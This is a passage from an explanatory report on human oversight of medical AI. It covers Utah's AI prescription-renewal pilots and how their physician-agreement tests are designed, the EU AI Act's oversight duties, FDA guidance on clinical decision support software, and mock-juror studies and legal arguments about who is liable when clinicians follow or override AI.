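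In the first stage, even these limits make the AI look safer than it is, because physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient. The record therefore reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physicians. The second stage is the first test of the AI's prescriptions without that protection.

Agreement rates are uncertain too. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The next table shows an AI's chance of passing two gates, the first hypothetical and the second Legion's, at different long-run rates of physician agreement.

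| True agreement rate | Chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 | Chance of over 98% agreement in 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 93% | 29% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 62% | Under 1% |
| 97% | 92% | 13% |
| 99% | Over 99% | 89% |

An AI that physicians agree with 93% of the time has more than a one in four chance of passing the looser gate. Legion's gate is much better at stopping weak systems, but it also holds back about one in ten systems whose true agreement rate is 99%. Doctronic's 91% would fail both gates, and the 97% would fail Legion's.

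An overall rate can also hide a problem with one drug. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, the average is little more than one patient per drug, and most patients will be taking common medicines. The first stage could therefore end with almost no evidence about the drugs most dangerous to renew by mistake. Requiring 250 renewals per drug class, as Dinsmore describes, would help considerably.

### Why agreement is not correctness

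Two AIs can have the same rate of agreement with physicians but differ greatly in how often they are wrong. Suppose physicians agree with each AI on 91 of 100 renewals. The first AI makes two mistakes, and the physicians catch both but also wrongly object to seven correct renewals. The second makes ten mistakes, and the physicians catch four and wrongly object to five correct renewals. The pilot's figures would be the same for both AIs, although the second is wrong five times as often.

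In Utah, there was a particular risk that the physicians and the AI would make the same mistakes, because the physicians judged renewals from information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what pharmacy records leave out. For example, a hospital may have stopped a drug that still looks active in those records, or a patient taking an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. If the patient doesn't mention the change and the AI doesn't uncover it, the physician will probably approve the renewal too. The physicians also knew what the AI had recommended, which could have made them less critical.

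The AI can also be right when a clinician disagrees with it. Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. Their leading diagnoses matched in 81%, and expert reviewers judged the AI's answer better in 36% of the rest. This was the company's own study and did not involve renewals, so it provides little evidence about the pilot's safety. It does illustrate how a test based on agreement can count an AI's correct answers against it.

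A stronger test would have physicians interview a random sample of patients themselves, with the full medical record but without seeing the AI's recommendation. The state could then compare the two decisions and follow the patients to see which was right. Nolla could learn a lot from outcomes alone, because it already sees its patients every week and could report how many improve and how many turn out to have something other than acne. Serious reactions to acne creams are so rare that counting them would reveal very little about the quality of the diagnoses.

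NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in the company's internal tests. That figure has the same limitation as Doctronic's.

### The licensing board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to immediately suspend Doctronic's pilot, which its members had learned about only after it started. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, to adjust doses and check for side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to letting an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

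The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was approving every renewal, that the AI asks the questions a clinician would ask, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They invited the board to examine the data with them.

The first of these points is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but not to the board's underlying worry about renewals without a physician's assessment. The pilot is designed to move towards such renewals.

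The state gives a better reply in its May memorandum, which is that ordinary renewals often get little attention. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. The fair comparison for the AI is therefore normal practice, not a careful consultation. But the pilot has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the AI or normal practice is safer. The state also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles.

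The state tightened the rules. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from Doctronic's list. Patients taking certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding, reduced alertness or other neurological signs, new medicines and planned procedures, and any positive answer would send them to a physician. They would also need a physician visit at about 90 days. These rules account for how much harm a mistake could do, which an overall agreement rate does not measure.

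The state was less strict about medical records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but still allow renewals for those who decline both. Officials feared that a firm requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. These patients stand to gain most from easier renewals, but they are also the least likely to have another clinician who would notice a mistake.

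The board had more influence over the next pilot. Nolla met with board members before getting approval, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

### Accountability and scope creep

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raised different concerns in a commentary that Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises. She thought the safeguards were meaningful, but noted that there was little evidence about the system before launch and no plan for an independent evaluation. Patients could also lose a reminder to have a check-up, since doctors use expiring prescriptions to get people into the clinic. It was unclear who would be held responsible for a harmful mistake, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability.

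The state has acted on several of these points. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that it published the five-month results, began an independent review of Doctronic, and in October announced a network of outside evaluators. The May memorandum proposed deleting Doctronic's claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), has forbidden such disclaimers from the start.

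Mello also warns of scope creep, which is harder to deal with. Once an AI system is in use, its maker may change it substantially without the scrutiny it first faced. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found some escalations overly cautious. Its other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add injectable drugs. Nolla's medical adviser would like to treat patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control.

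Each of these changes would weaken the evidence from the earlier stages. Tuning the AI to escalate less would help some of the nine patients in 100 whose escalations looked unnecessary, but it would probably also miss some of the 19 whose escalations the physicians had endorsed. An agreement rate measured before the change cannot show how many. The safest policy would be to require physician approval before release again whenever a company changes the AI's threshold, adds a class of drug or admits a new group of patients. Physicians would need to review only the affected cases, so a small change would not mean restarting the whole pilot.

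Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants common standards for deciding when a clinical AI is ready to practise, similar to licensing for doctors. Utah's pilots show the need for them, since Legion and Doctronic both renew prescriptions but only Legion has to meet numerical thresholds for agreement.

The American Medical Association takes a firmer position. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says AI can help doctors but should not practise medicine on its own. He told the Los Angeles Times that an AI doing so would have to meet the same very high standards as humans, and doubted that it could. Small pilots without a comparison group are unlikely to settle whether it can.

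Utah officials now seem to accept that later checks are no substitute for advance approval. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) analyses a draft law they published in November. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. Neither checking a sample nor reviewing a decision after it had reached the patient would count. By that definition, only the first stage of each pilot includes meaningful review. If the draft became law, even an AI that had passed every gate would need a temporary sandbox agreement to operate without physician approval.

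## Law and liability when a clinician oversees or overrides AI

The European Union's AI Act requires less than the "meaningful review" in Utah's draft law. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, but it doesn't require a clinician to check every case.

### What the maker must provide

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the maker to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers do five things. The examples in the table are invented.

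| Overseers must be able to | Example with chest X-ray software |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot malfunctions | Radiologists know that the maker tested it only on adults |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes tumours that the software missed |
| Interpret the output correctly | Radiologists know that a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of cancer |
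| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A radiologist can reopen an X-ray that the software has cleared |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The hospital can switch off automatic reporting and send every X-ray to a radiologist |

Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The maker can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the hospital to carry out.

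Autonomous AI such as ChestLink could probably meet these requirements. A hospital could audit the X-rays it closes, reopen any of them and switch the software off. But the power to override a result doesn't protect a patient if no clinician opens the case. The Act is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces. Two competent people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but Article 14 has no similar rule for a diagnosis.

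### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think the system puts patients at risk, it must tell the maker and the authorities and stop using the system.

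The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which can be too short when a diagnosis is delayed. At least half of the Leeds lung cancer patients whose first X-ray was negative waited more than six months for a diagnosis. If an AI had cleared those X-rays, its logs could have been deleted before the diagnosis. Article 26 requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so hospitals have good reason to keep logs for longer.

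Another gap in Article 26 is that it mentions competence and authority but not time, unless "support" includes time. A hospital could appoint well-trained radiologists and still give them too many scans to check properly. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article by Davy van de Sande and colleagues, who argue that oversight protects patients only if clinicians know the system, have the time to assess its output and the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice.

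### Awareness as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch because the maker has to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the hospital, under conditions the maker does not control. Awareness may not help much either, since planted errors could still mislead the Lahore physicians after training.

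The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on an AI, a regulator would need to know the right decision, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that nobody knows this for many decisions. It is easier to establish in medicine than in most fields, because a biopsy or later illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right. Hospitals could also test their staff on past cases with known errors. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and to hold both makers and users accountable.

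Article 14 does not mention under-reliance, which was the larger problem among the endoscopists who looked for cancer in Barrett's oesophagus. Training that only taught staff to be suspicious of AI could satisfy the article's wording on automation bias and still make diagnosis worse.

### Which products, and from when

Most diagnostic AI will count as high-risk under the Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this category covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Most software that reads scans or supports clinical decisions falls into this category. The main exception is a narrow group of low-risk devices that makers can certify themselves.

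These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

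The rules could change again before then. Industry groups had asked the EU to regulate medical AI through device law alone, and the Omnibus did not do this. But on 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and asked the Commission to write rules tailored to medical AI. The committee's negotiating position is not law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee still wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

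### The American test

The EU imposes oversight duties on products that it already regulates. In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software helps determine whether it counts as a medical device at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains four conditions in US law. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all of them:

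1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, written reports and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

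Software that analyses images therefore remains a device, however good its explanations are. The FDA counts pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, along with X-rays and other scans. The FDA generally does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, but it does if the program also analyses the image.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by stating who the software is for and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, including the patients in the data and any groups for whom it may work poorly. The software should flag missing or unexpected information for each patient. A physician needs much the same information when an AI hands over a case.

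Time-critical software fails the fourth condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. The pathology experiment modestly supports this, since experts gave the AI slightly more weight when they were short of time.

The guidance does not say exactly how urgent a decision has to be for the FDA to regulate the software that informs it. The FDA would regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, but not software that uses the same data to estimate longer-term risk. Software that predicts an event in the next week could fall into either category. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2022 guidance left the same question open. The new version moved urgency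 from the third condition to the fourth without changing the overall approach.

The next table applies the four conditions to some typical tools.

| Software | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marks suspicious areas on mammograms | Device | Analyses an image |
| Suggests diagnoses from typed notes, for a doctor with time to check them | Outside device rules, if it shows its basis | Can meet all four conditions |
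| Recommends brain surgery during trauma care | Device | No time to review the basis |
| Suggests possible diagnoses to patients | Device | Advises patients directly |

AI Consult, the Kenyan tool, would be hard to classify under these rules. It reads typed notes, and clinicians can wait a few minutes before acting on most of its advice, but not on a red alert about an infant with low oxygen.

The fourth condition concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, not whether they do it. Physicians in the skin disease study could read the assistant's sources, but those who thought a source supported a wrong answer often gave up a correct one. If a tool meets all four conditions, its maker does not need the FDA's permission to sell it, so a busy clinician may be the main safeguard against its mistakes. Device status does not mean that a clinician must review each case. For example, the FDA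 authorised IDx-DR to screen for eye disease without that review.

### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance settles who is liable when a patient is harmed. A clinician can face blame for following an AI that was wrong or for overriding one that was right. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overriding a correct AI is the greater legal risk.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits. In one case a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a chest abnormality in a patient who died after treatment came too late. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI was involved, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often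 it made mistakes. The table shows results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Compared with cases without AI, the defence did slightly better when the AI also made the mistake and much worse when the AI was correct.

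When a disease is rare, most AI flags can be false alarms, so radiologists are often right to dismiss them. Jurors who hear that the AI found the bleed may not realise this. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and says knowing its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicted it. A hospital's records of how often its AI raises false alarms would therefore be useful evidence at trial.

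### Reading the scan twice

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment, which used the same brain bleed but varied how the radiologist read the scan. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist had seen no bleeding, and the patient had received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

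With one reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) with two readings. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read once, but the relative increase calculated from these counts is 41%.

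Two readings brought the share close to the 56% found in the first study when no AI was involved. The experiment cannot show whether participants valued the extra reading or the radiologist's having made a judgment before seeing the AI's. It also does not show that this order leads to better diagnoses. Trials comparing the two orders gave mixed results, so the legally safer order may sometimes be less accurate.

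Unlike the participants in these experiments, jurors in real trials hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before a trial. Both studies concerned missed disease. Neither included a case in which a radiologist accepted a false alarm and harmed a healthy patient, so the evidence covers only part of the risk of following a wrong AI.

Even so, doctors may act on what they expect jurors to think. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then have unnecessary tests. Two radiologists in the Munich aneurysm study had said much the same about their own decisions.

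### A cyst that the AI calls suspicious

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes this dilemma in a routine clinic. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to justify the decision and reassure the patient, and may face a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right.

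Some invented numbers show how the doctor's interests and the patient's can diverge. Suppose that 3% of nodules like this one, which the doctor considers harmless and the AI considers suspicious, are cancer. Let H be the harm of a delayed cancer diagnosis divided by the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if:

chance of cancer > 1 / (1 + H)

If H is 20 for the patient, the threshold is 4.8%, so the patient is better off without a biopsy. Performing biopsies on 100 such patients would cause 97 units of harm, while performing none would cause 60. But the doctor also has to worry about being sued, and patients rarely sue over a biopsy that finds nothing. If this worry makes a delayed diagnosis 100 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy to the doctor, the threshold falls to 1%, and the doctor will order the biopsy.

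The doctor is unlikely to know the 3% figure. A hospital could estimate it by recording every disagreement between its doctors and the AI and following up the patients. It could then write a rule for disagreements. For example, a second doctor who has not seen the AI's result could examine the images. If that doctor also sees a cyst, the patient could have a repeat scan in a few months instead of a biopsy. The patient would get an independent opinion, and the doctor would have a hospital policy to point to if the AI proves right.

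Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude more broadly that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They say this approach assumes that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. Article 14 places duties on the maker, but a maker could meet several of them by supplying a warning about automation bias and a way to override the output. Any error that then got through might look like the doctor's fault.

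### Price's case for AI that is safe without oversight

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, takes this criticism further in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Medical AI can fail in ways that its developers do not notice. One program for detecting pneumonia worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.
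2. Regulators and hospitals catch some of these problems and leave the rest to clinicians. Hospitals with little money or few specialists leave more, because they cannot test the software themselves.
3. Catching the remaining errors takes skill and time. Clinicians often fail to recognise a flawed or biased model even with tools meant to expose the flaw.
4. Many clinicians lack the skill, the time or both, and poorly funded settings are the most rushed.
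5. A system that is safe only under careful supervision is therefore unsafe in many of the places that could benefit from it most. Some systems should be safe without it.

Price wants the FDA to have developers test how their products perform with minimal clinician oversight, and to have experts check random samples after the products go on sale. Until such systems exist, hospitals should give clinicians a clear, limited role in oversight, with training and support.

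The first four steps are well supported, and the experiments with wrong advice strengthen the third. Those experiments show that a clinician's review is often unreliable, but not that an AI would be safe without it. Showing that would require testing, and the pneumonia program shows how difficult this would be. A system that performed well alone at one hospital could fail at the next, so someone would have to retest it in the clinics least able to pay for testing. Price's random checks would help, but a small audit can easily miss a doubling in serious errors.

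The right comparison for autonomous AI also depends on the setting. In a city hospital, the alternative is a radiologist. In a rural clinic, it may be a wait of several weeks or no reading at all, so an AI that makes more errors than a radiologist could still leave patients better off.

### Who answers for the decision

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) covers a commentary in which two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, argue that clinicians should keep a role even if AI becomes more accurate. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, often with no single correct answer. Good care sometimes departs from the textbook because patients have other illnesses, difficult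 circumstances or goals that the guidelines did not anticipate, and someone has to be accountable for those decisions.

Parsons and Rodman therefore see accountability as the clinician's lasting role, and define it as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They think a doctor who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. Utah is testing a different view with waivers that could eventually let an AI issue some prescriptions that no clinician has considered.

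This is compatible with much of Price's argument. An AI could report a normal X-ray alone while a doctor still decided how to treat the patient's cough. The two positions conflict where a diagnosis largely determines the treatment, or where there is no doctor to take responsibility. The thyroid case also shows that having a stake in the outcome can distort a decision, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a biopsy the patient would be better off without.

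Parsons and Rodman add that accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. A doctor who signs off hundreds of AI reports without time to read them does not meet that condition, even if the law treats the signature as oversight. When an AI clears an X-ray alone, no clinician has reasoned about it, so responsibility for a wrong all-clear should rest with the hospital that chose to use the software this way and the company that made it.
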